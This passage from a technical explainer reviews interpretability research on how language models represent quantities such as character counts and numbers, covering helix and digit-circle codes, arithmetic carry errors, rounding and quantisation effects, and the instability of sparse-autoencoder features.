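The researchers replaced the character count in three early layers for the last two tokens, keeping the two counts six characters apart as in the original text. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activations changed whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining. The count therefore meets Harding's three conditions for representation, including the possibility of error, because the model acts on a false count when someone inserts one.

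Gurnee and colleagues also traced how the model computes the character count. Heads in the first layer in effect count the tokens since the last line break, multiply that number by the average token length of about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads account for most of the count, and heads in the second layer refine it.

These heads find the start of the line by attending to the last line break. Some of them also attend to the string "@@", which programmers' tools use to mark where a passage of code begins in a list of edits. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction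 were mostly symbols from code. One explanation they suggest is that the model misapplies a rule it learned from code. If so, the model mispredicted the line break because a specific internal count was wrong, as the 72 was in the stopping-distance program.

The evidence is unusually complete, but it comes from a favourable case. The researchers deliberately chose a task that the model does well and that is common in its training data, and they suspect this is why the mechanism was so clear. They did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words made of several tokens.

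### What a straight-line probe misses

A linear probe predicted the character count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, meaning that its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. This result alone doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

The probe works because some combination of coordinates rises steadily with the count, which can happen even when the values lie on a curve. On a spiral staircase, for example, the height of a step gives its number exactly, although the steps don't lie on a straight line. Treating the curve as a straight line causes problems when somebody uses the probe to change the value. Moving straight up from step 10 by the height of three steps ends in mid-air, because step 13 is further round the staircase.

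*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, demonstrates this with a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to an unrelated position. The network is much simpler than a language model, but the same problem could affect any steering vector that cuts across a curve.

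Researchers can also look for the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They also didn't expect the model to store the line width only on the line-break tokens. They found the right quantities through the dictionary of features, but dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The roles of these features became clear only when the researchers measured them on text with known widths and counts.

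### Written numbers as a helix

A number such as 37 reaches many models as a single token, so the model has to learn what it stands for. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in three models, mainly GPT-J. They found that the activation for a number a from 0 to 99 is close to a combination of a itself and its position on four circles:

h ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

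where C is a table of fitted constants. A circle with period T returns to its starting point after T numbers. The number 37 lies 0.7 of the way around the circle with period 10, and so do 7 and 97. One circle and a straight line together make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for the version with four circles too.

When numbers are represented as angles on a circle, they can be added by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180 degrees. These add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2 and 90 degrees, which add up to 223.2 degrees, the position of 62. The second circle gives the whole answer, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the first, so the last digit can be read from it even when the activations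 are noisy. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add in this way, and they found that later activations in GPT-J fit a helix for the sum a + b. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the correct answer, compared with inserting the right number's entire activation, its nine main PCA directions, or a polynomial in a.

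| Task | Entire activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix works well for addition and subtraction. On three other tasks it does worse than PCA, so the activation probably contains something useful that the helix leaves out. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the measure compares one token's logit across runs, and the model's function does not strictly determine that logit. The helix also has a limited range. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

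Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence for such a code. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a Fourier transform to the vectors that represent numbers in many language models and found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The same components appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained several networks on the same text. In a transformer, a linear probe could usually read a number's last digit from its vector. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the component with period 10 was stronger, but the probe did no better than chance.

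An example like those in the proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores each number from 0 to 99 as the sum of its two digits. On average, the stored value is one higher for numbers ending in 7 than for numbers ending in 6, so the values have a component with period 10. But 19, 28 and 37 are all stored as 10, so no probe can recover their last digits from the stored value.

### One circle for each digit

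*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) proposes that language models represent each digit of a number on a separate circle. Levy and Geva trained one probe per digit on numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes recovered all the digits of a new number 91 to 92 per cent of the time. A probe that read the entire value from one circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time, and probes for digits in most other bases did poorly. The base-10 pattern does not depend on the tokenizer splitting numbers into digits, since Mistral's does this but Llama's has a single token for each number up to 999.

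Levy and Geva tried to change a digit by moving its activation to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. Flipping the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. They asked Llama to copy the number by adding zero to it. The output was exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and close to it in about half. A comparable change along a straight line produced the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time. So the model makes some use of the circles, but researchers can decode a digit far more reliably than they can change it. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other representations of the number, or may have copied some of the information elsewhere before the change.

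### Size on a logarithmic scale

According to Weber's law in psychology, the smallest difference people notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for a similar pattern in Llama and Mistral models by measuring the distances between their activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, because both pairs have a ratio of 2. In every layer of the upper half of both models, differences in the logarithm predicted the distances between activations better than plain differences did.

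In a further analysis, the logarithm explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in the distances, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but less important than magnitude. However, this analysis tested the number of digits, whereas Levy and Geva's circles encode their values. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero, the exception being the number 15. A circle for the last digit would put 20, 70 and 500 in the same place, so these numbers could hardly reveal it.

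The percentages describe distances between activations, which also contain much other information. Cacioli also cautions that the models may not store a logarithm as a single number, since any smooth curve that compresses large numbers in a similar way would give similar distances. The layer where the pattern is clearest is not necessarily where a model uses it. In Llama, shifting an early activation along a direction for magnitude affected comparisons of two numbers about four times as much as shifting it in a random direction. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

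Durations and lengths showed the logarithmic pattern too, but the pattern depended on how the text expressed them. The activations for two equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than those for two different durations in the same unit. The models also did no better than chance at identifying which of two durations or distances was larger. These models do not appear to convert such quantities to a common internal unit.

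*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested whether a probe can read a number's logarithm directly, using questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. In Mistral 7B, a linear probe predicted the logarithm with an R² above 0.998 and a typical error of 2.3 per cent in the number itself. On scientific papers from arXiv, a probe reached an R² of 0.51 and a typical error of 19 per cent.

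The near-perfect result depends heavily on the uniform format of the questions. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary decimals. Numbers in papers also have many roles, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these roles in different sets of directions. The models also made poor use of the information. Probes identified the larger number in more than 93 per cent of the questions, while the same seven models answered only 50 to 70 per cent correctly.

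### Several codes for one number

These codes overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit is the same as Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 10. The circle for the tens digit is also close to the one with period 100. The number 37 is at 108 degrees on the tens-digit circle and 133.2 degrees on the period-100 circle, and the two angles never differ by more than 32.4 degrees for numbers below 100. A probe for one would therefore pick up much of the other. The angles change differently between 39 and 40, where the tens-digit angle jumps by 36 degrees and the period-100 angle advances by only 3.6.

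A logarithmic pattern can coexist with the circles, since features combine by addition and a vector with thousands of coordinates has room for all of them. The codes also have different uses. On a logarithmic scale, 399 and 400 are almost identical, which is fine for estimating size but not for writing the number down. Cacioli makes a similar argument about earlier studies that disagreed over whether numbers lie on a line or a logarithmic curve. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range, so linear probes can succeed on it.

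A model may not rely on a code that can be read out of it, and this varies between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched for the directions that control the answer to a sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions most like the circles accounted for 84 per cent of the effect of changing the number. In Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that also accepts images, they accounted for only 23 per cent. The researchers therefore used a training procedure to find 22 directions in Gemma along which swapping the activations swaps the answers.

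The directions found separately for sums in text and sums in images differed, and using one set in place of the other recovered only 53 per cent of the effect for the same operation. After rotation and rescaling, the figure rose to 91 per cent. A change from 52 to 71 is therefore a similar step for text and images, but the image step points in a different direction and is about 0.65 times as long. Even within one model, an engineer can't convert the length of a step into a difference between numbers without knowing what kind of input the number came from.

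A further experiment separated the number from the digit that the model is about to write. Gemma writes an answer such as 52 one digit at a time. Of the 22 directions, 9 directly affect the choice of the next digit, and the other 13 do not. If the answer is 52 and the researchers replace the number in those 13 directions with 57, the model should still write 5 first, since both numbers begin with 5, and then write 7. Across such pairs, the first digit almost always stayed the same, and the second matched the inserted number in 77.6 per cent of cases. So just before the model writes the 5, its activation holds both the next digit and information about the rest of the answer, largely in separate directions.

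So a model may not have a single internal value for each number. A precise claim has to specify the layer, the kind of input and the task for which the model uses the value. Having several codes could still help an engineer look for faults, because the codes ought to agree. Suppose the digit circles give 325 and a probe for magnitude gives 375, which is 15 per cent higher. If the probe is usually accurate to 2.3 per cent, one of the two codes is probably wrong. If its error is 19 per cent, as Yuchi and colleagues found on scientific papers, the difference could easily be noise. In either case, the engineer would have to change each code separately to find out which one the model uses.

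## How precise internal values are and which ones matter

A 15 per cent gap between two readings of the same number may be a fault or noise, depending on how precise the readings are. The engineer knew that the speed in the stopping-distance program was precise to 1 m/s, but she has to measure the precision of a value inside a network herself.

A digit is significant if it carries information, and a value is significant if the output depends on it. For example, the digit-adding network with three middle neurons computes i + j exactly but never uses the result, so the digits of that value carry information even though the value doesn't affect the output.

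### How digits get lost

An error in an input can grow on its way to the output. Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so a speed that is 1 per cent too high gives a distance about 2 per cent too long. The ratio of the two percentages is called the condition number, and here it is 2. Subtraction can make it much larger. Suppose an obstacle is 40.12 metres away, and the program subtracts the stopping distance to find how much room will be left:

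```
40.12 - 40.00 = 0.12
40.12 - 40.04 = 0.08
```

The stopping distance in the second line is only 0.1 per cent longer, but the remaining room is a third smaller. The condition number is 40/0.12, or about 333, so the result loses about log₁₀ 333 ≈ 2.5 significant digits.

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses a version of the condition number that, for a table of weights, equals the most the table can stretch a vector divided by the least. A table that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1 has a condition number of 100. It turns (0, 1) into (0, 0.1). If a 1 per cent error changes the input to (0.01, 1), the output becomes (0.1, 0.1), and the error in the output is as large as the correct output.

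Computers also add errors by rounding the result of each operation. The largest relative error from one rounding is called the machine precision. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 0.0039 for BF16 and 0.00049 for FP16, two 16-bit formats in which language models commonly run. BF16 is therefore accurate to between two and three decimal digits, and FP16 to slightly more than three. Near 40, the numbers that BF16 can store are 0.25 apart, so it would store both 40.12 and 40.00 as 40, and the remaining room would come out as zero instead of 0.12. In FP16 it would come out as 0.125.

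### Measuring precision by removing digits

Quantisation stores a model's values with fewer bits. Engineers use it mainly to save memory, but it also tests how precise those values need to be. If the model's loss stays the same, the discarded digits were unnecessary.

The usual 8-bit scheme rounds every number to a whole multiple of a step size, from −127 to 127 steps. The largest number that has to fit determines the step size. Kim and colleagues applied this to the residual stream after every block in five models with a billion parameters. They used either one step size for all tokens at a layer or a separate one for each token. The table shows how much the loss rose. GCT and nGPT are the designs that keep every token's vector at a fixed length.

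| Design | Loss before rounding | 8 bits, shared step | 8 bits, step per token | 4 bits, step per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style (Pre-LN) | 2.759 | +3.018 | +0.049 | +7.101 |
| LLaMA style | 2.744 | +5.513 | +0.030 | +5.474 |
| QK-Norm | 2.737 | +5.426 | +0.021 | +5.230 |
| nGPT | 2.751 | +0.032 | +0.008 | +4.661 |
| GCT | 2.756 | +0.009 | +0.001 | +0.739 |

When all tokens shared one quantization step, 8-bit storage ruined the three ordinary designs but barely affected the other two. Giving each token its own step removed most of the difference, so the ordinary designs could also work with 8 bits if the step suited the token.

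Token vectors in an ordinary stream differ in size. Let κ be the size of the largest divided by the size of the smallest. Kim and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the smallest token loses log₂ κ bits of precision when tokens share a step.

Suppose κ is 16. The large token's biggest coordinate is 127, so the step between stored values is 1. Another token has the same proportions but is 16 times smaller, so its biggest coordinate is about 8. It can use only the levels from −8 to 8, roughly what 4-bit storage would give it, so it loses log₂ 16 = 4 bits of precision. A coordinate of 40 in the large token becomes 2.5 in the small one, and the computer has to store it as 2 or 3, an error of 20 per cent. The next layer's normalisation brings the two tokens back to the same size, but it scales up the error too, so the small token has 32 or 48 where the large one has 40.

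The formula describes a worst case, and typical rounding errors are smaller. It also cannot explain the last column, where GCT does far better than nGPT although κ is close to 1 in both. Kim and colleagues note that even with equal sizes, one coordinate can be much larger than the others within a token, and rounding errors can build up from block to block.

When the rounding step is set separately for each token, 8-bit rounding changes a coordinate by at most 0.4 per cent of the token's largest coordinate, and 4-bit rounding by up to 7 per cent. The models tolerated 8-bit rounding but mostly failed with 4-bit, so their streams seem to need roughly two decimal digits of precision. That figure is for the vector as a whole, and an individual coordinate may carry less information, because a layer adds up about 1,800 coordinates and many of the rounding errors cancel.

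The weights needed fewer digits. Storing each weight in 4 bits, using separate step sizes for different parts of each table, raised the loss by at most 0.045 in any of the five designs.

### Noise in represented quantities

A computer may store an activation to three digits even when the quantity it represents is much less certain. When Gurnee and colleagues read the character count from a model's activations, their typical error was 5 characters. That is 12 per cent of a count of 42, so only the first digit is reliable. They take the error as a sign of noise in the representation itself, although a better probe might reduce it.

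An error of 5 is compatible with the linear probe's R² of 0.985. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of 43, so an error of 5 leaves 5²/43², or 1.3 per cent, of the variance unexplained. R² measures error relative to the spread of the data, so it can be close to 1 even when individual readings are too rough for an engineer's purpose.

In addition, noise of this kind can produce a wrong answer. A language model writes a sum from left to right, so it has to know what will be carried into a column before it has written the digits to the right of it. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, define the carry potential of the hundreds column as

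Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

Rounding Φ down gives the carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The sum is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with an error ε and rounds the estimate down. They assume that ε follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number, and the second covers those that reach the next one. With σ = 0.05, a potential of 1.51 is almost perfectly safe, because the nearest whole number is about ten standard deviations away. A potential of 1.95 is one standard deviation below 2, so the model should carry 2 instead of 1 in 16 per cent of such cases.

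They tested this on 10,000 problems in which Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. The errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number, and the best fit had a σ of 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers and to 0.25 with five. When σ is 0.25, even a potential of 1.5, midway between two whole numbers, gives a wrong carry about 5 per cent of the time.

The errors are "noise" only in the sense that Φ alone doesn't predict them. Running the same problem twice in the same way gives the same answer.

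Wen and colleagues found support for this account by pushing final-layer activations along the direction from a carry of 1 to a carry of 2. In an example with Φ = 1.96, the model had wrongly written 5 instead of 4, and a push of 0.1 back towards the lower carry corrected the digit. Examples further from the boundary, with Φ = 1.62 and 2.36, needed pushes of about 0.5 to change. The carry also seems to be less precise than the rest of the calculation. When the researchers used probes to correct the model's digits, 96.0 per cent were right if they supplied the true carry and read the column's own sum from the activations, compared with 90.5 per cent if they supplied the true sum and read the carry.

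Noise at a boundary does not explain all arithmetic errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted the same formula to multiplication errors in Qwen3.5-2B and got an R² of −1.74, so it predicted worse than a flat line. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent by chance. A model that represents numbers partly on a circle with period 2 could make errors like this, because it might encode whether a digit is odd or even without encoding which digit it is. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model.

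*AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes addition errors with a single number, the probability p of getting a "close" carry wrong. If p is 5 per cent and the carries are independent, a model gets all 15 of 15 close carries right 46 per cent of the time. This description matched the errors of some models but not others.

### When rounding changes the answer

Rounding errors in arithmetic can change what a model writes. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software for running language models chooses the order of addition according to the shape of the data. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different logits when it is processed together with other people's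 prompts.

These differences can change the output even under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware in BF16 and in FP16. Across six models, the two formats produced different text for between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts.

They traced most of this to near-ties between two tokens. Rounding typically moved a logit by about 0.026 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. If the top two logits are 12.00 and 11.99, and rounding lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the winner changes. The same rounding wouldn't change the winner if the logits were 12 and 10. As in the braking example, the subtraction is ill-conditioned because the result depends on a small difference between two larger numbers.

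TinyLlama's two versions wrote different text for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those, the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other where the texts first differed. Du and colleagues then recalculated the logits in a 32-bit format whenever the gap was that small, and the two versions' texts matched for 22 of the 30. The other 29 had wider gaps, which they attribute to errors from earlier layers. Recalculating the logits at every step helped slightly less than doing so only when the gap was small, because it introduced differences at steps where there had been none.

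One changed token can alter everything after it. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 answers were right in one number format and wrong in the other, although the overall scores were almost the same, at 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16. Reasoning models write long texts before answering, so the differences have more chances to build up. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites a drift of up to 9 per cent in one such model's accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found almost no variation in the models' probabilities when the computers used 32 bits throughout.

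Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) report in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* that a tiny change in the early layers of a network either grows rapidly or disappears. Changes below a certain threshold, which depends on the input, vanish, and the output stays constant. When changes are somewhat larger, rounding errors dominate the result. The output follows the real change in the input only when that change is larger still.

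An engineer who compares activations from two machines should expect them to differ in the last digits. If the machines generate different text, that doesn't prove that either is faulty.

### Measuring how much a value matters

An ablation is an intervention that removes a value so researchers can measure how much the loss rises. The result depends on what they replace the value with. Zero also removes any constant part that later layers rely on, while the value's average over many inputs removes only the part that varies between inputs.

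How much a direction matters also depends on the inputs. The directions that represent the character count, for example, matter mainly just before a line break, so they would look unimportant in an average over all text.

The size of an activation is a poor guide to how much it matters, although reading it off is quicker than ablation. A neuron with a value of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the next sum, while one with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 4 adds 2.

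Sun, Chen and colleagues reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a handful of activations in language models can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others. Attention heads put much of their weight on the tokens that hold these activations. Setting the activations to zero ruined the models, but fixing them at their averages made almost no difference. Their values hardly changed from one input to another, so they act as constants that the network needs and carry almost no information about the text.

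A single weight can be just as critical. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues found that removing one weight out of billions could make a model's perplexity about a thousand times higher and its answers no better than guesses. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the critical one, did far less damage. The critical weights produce very large activations of the kind Sun's group had described.

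Later work suggests that these extremes come from the network's design and that not every language model needs them. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that adding a trained gate to the output of attention greatly reduced the massive activations and the concentration of attention on a few tokens.

### Whether a small value can be the strongest match

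*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2024) argues that a smaller activation means a closer match to a feature, whereas researchers usually assume that a higher activation means more of the feature is present. A neuron's weighted sum w·x + b is zero on a plane of inputs, and its absolute value divided by the length of w is the distance from that plane. If training places the plane through the typical examples of a class, the best match has the smallest distance. A neuron that computes |v − 20|, where v is a car's speed in m/s, outputs 0 at 20 m/s and 15 at 35 m/s.

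Oursland tested this on small networks with one hidden layer, using either the ReLU or the absolute value, trained to recognise handwritten digits. When he multiplied all the hidden values by factors from 0.1 to 2, accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent for the ReLU and 99 per cent for the absolute value. Cutting off everything above half the maximum also made little difference. Shifting the values was much more harmful. Accuracy fell once the shift exceeded about 2 or 3 per cent of a neuron's range with the ReLU, or 1 per cent with the absolute value. He concludes that the networks rely on distances from the plane and not on large values.

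The evidence for this is weak. In these networks the hidden layer feeds straight into the output layer, so doubling every hidden value doubles every score, apart from the added constants, and the highest score usually stays highest whatever the values mean. Oursland suggests that the softmax may hide the effect of scaling. A shift applied to every neuron at once adds up in the next layer, so it could harm performance under either reading. The cut-off test is more informative because it shows that the exact size of a large value often doesn't matter, but a detector that is either on or off would pass it too. Oursland concedes that he cannot rule out the usual reading, because nobody has defined it precisely enough to test.

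The reading is most plausible for the absolute value, which current language models rarely use. A ReLU outputs zero for every input on one side of the plane, so a zero could mean either a perfect match or an input far away on that side. Still, a neuron could compute |v − 20|. Researchers often name a neuron after the inputs that give it the highest values, so they would label this one "very fast or very slow cars" and miss the match at v = 20.

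## Whether a feature keeps its meaning

In the stopping-distance program, v holds a speed on every run, and anyone who rereads the code finds the same v. The features that researchers find in a network may be less constant. Retraining the sparse autoencoder may produce a dictionary that lacks a given feature. The feature's label may stop fitting when the text changes, and another model may not have the feature at all. An engineer needs to know how likely these problems are before she uses a feature to look for faults, because a reading that looks wrong may only mean that the label doesn't apply.

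### Training the autoencoder again

A sparse autoencoder uses a layer of neurons to compute its coefficients z from an activation h, then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = Dz + b.

Each column of D is one entry in the dictionary. In the standard form, training minimises the squared error of ĥ plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each activation. Both versions have many local minima (settings that no small adjustment can improve), so starting training from different random weights can lead to different final settings.

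Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Since the order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair entries across the two autoencoders so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in both the encoder E and the decoder D. Only 42 per cent of entries were shared, and the figure was 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B.

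They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. About 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Pythia's weights never changed, so the differences come entirely from the autoencoders, not from function-preserving changes to the model.

Many of the entries without a counterpart still seemed meaningful. Paulo and Belrose scored an entry's description from 0 to 1 by testing how well it predicts which texts activate the entry. One entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the second dictionary, with a cosine of only 0.10, seemed to respond to fragments of longer words. They chose this example because the contrast was so large, but it shows that a single dictionary can miss a feature that people would easily understand.

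The amount of disagreement depends on how the dictionaries are designed and trained. It fell with longer training and rose as entries were added. In earlier studies with smaller dictionaries and the standard penalty, separate runs on GPT-2 shared more than 90 per cent of their entries.

### Unstable entries in a stable space

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which entries fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and calculated how often each entry had a match in the other 95 runs. On average, an entry had a match in about 75 per cent of them. They classed 52 per cent of entries as stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent as unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

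Removing stable entries affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable one. They chose this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable entries were active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. The descriptions of unstable entries also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them and "phrase" in 4 per cent, compared with 11 and 32 per cent for stable entries.

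These effects are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable entry could still matter on the rare input where a model fails, just as the directions for the character count matter mainly before a line break.

Two runs can also have no matching entries and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run finds three entries along the axes: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another finds (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and (0.33, −0.67, 0.67), which are also perpendicular to one another. No entry in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any entry in the other, so none of them match, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

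Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. The directions that best captured the unstable entries of one run also captured those of other runs well. They also created artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

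But the shared space in GPT-2 is large. The unstable entries spread over roughly 60 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the variance in an average set of directions. Agreement between runs is therefore less striking than it would be for a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their mechanism may not explain every unstable entry.

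Autoencoder designs that give more stable dictionaries tend to reconstruct the activations less accurately. The table compares four types at similar levels of sparsity. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each dictionary entry, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k at once.

| Type | Active entries | Variance reconstructed | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
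| Standard penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8 per cent of TopK entries were still unstable. Pooling the dictionaries from several runs worked better. The researchers kept the entries that reappeared most often and briefly trained the combined dictionary, which then reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. An engineer who can do several runs can therefore at least find out which of her labels depend on the seed.

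### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also choose the number of dictionary entries before training. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. If autoencoders found such a set, a large enough dictionary would contain it, and adding more entries would change nothing.

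A larger dictionary often divides a feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into features for letters, for digits and for encoded ordinary text. Splitting doesn't have to cause trouble, because an engineer who knows all the parts can add them back together.

Larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. The reconstruction usually improved when the added entry had no close match in the smaller dictionary, and usually got worse when it had one, because both entries then contributed the same information. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded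 to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary's errors were especially large on text that activated that entry.

However, a bigger dictionary can change what the entries represent as well as add detail. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries could give each combination its own entry and use only one at a time. The penalty favours the second dictionary, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

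To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each entry from about four of its own 2,304 entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model identified the original entry from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

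This is good evidence that many entries are not atomic, but their parts may not be atomic either. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance among the original entries, and Leask and colleagues had to choose its size too. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Gaps behind a good label

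The penalty can also give an entry a coefficient of zero on inputs that clearly fit its label. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1), so the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An autoencoder could use both entries at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. It could also point the "short" entry along (0.71, 0.71) and use it alone at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is equally exact and the penalty falls to 1.41, but the "starts with S" entry now has a coefficient of zero on "short".

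Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, an entry for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The entry was active on most S words but stayed at zero on "short", which the model could spell. A separate entry for "short" contributed about as much of the S direction instead. Once the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" entry, ablating that entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer.

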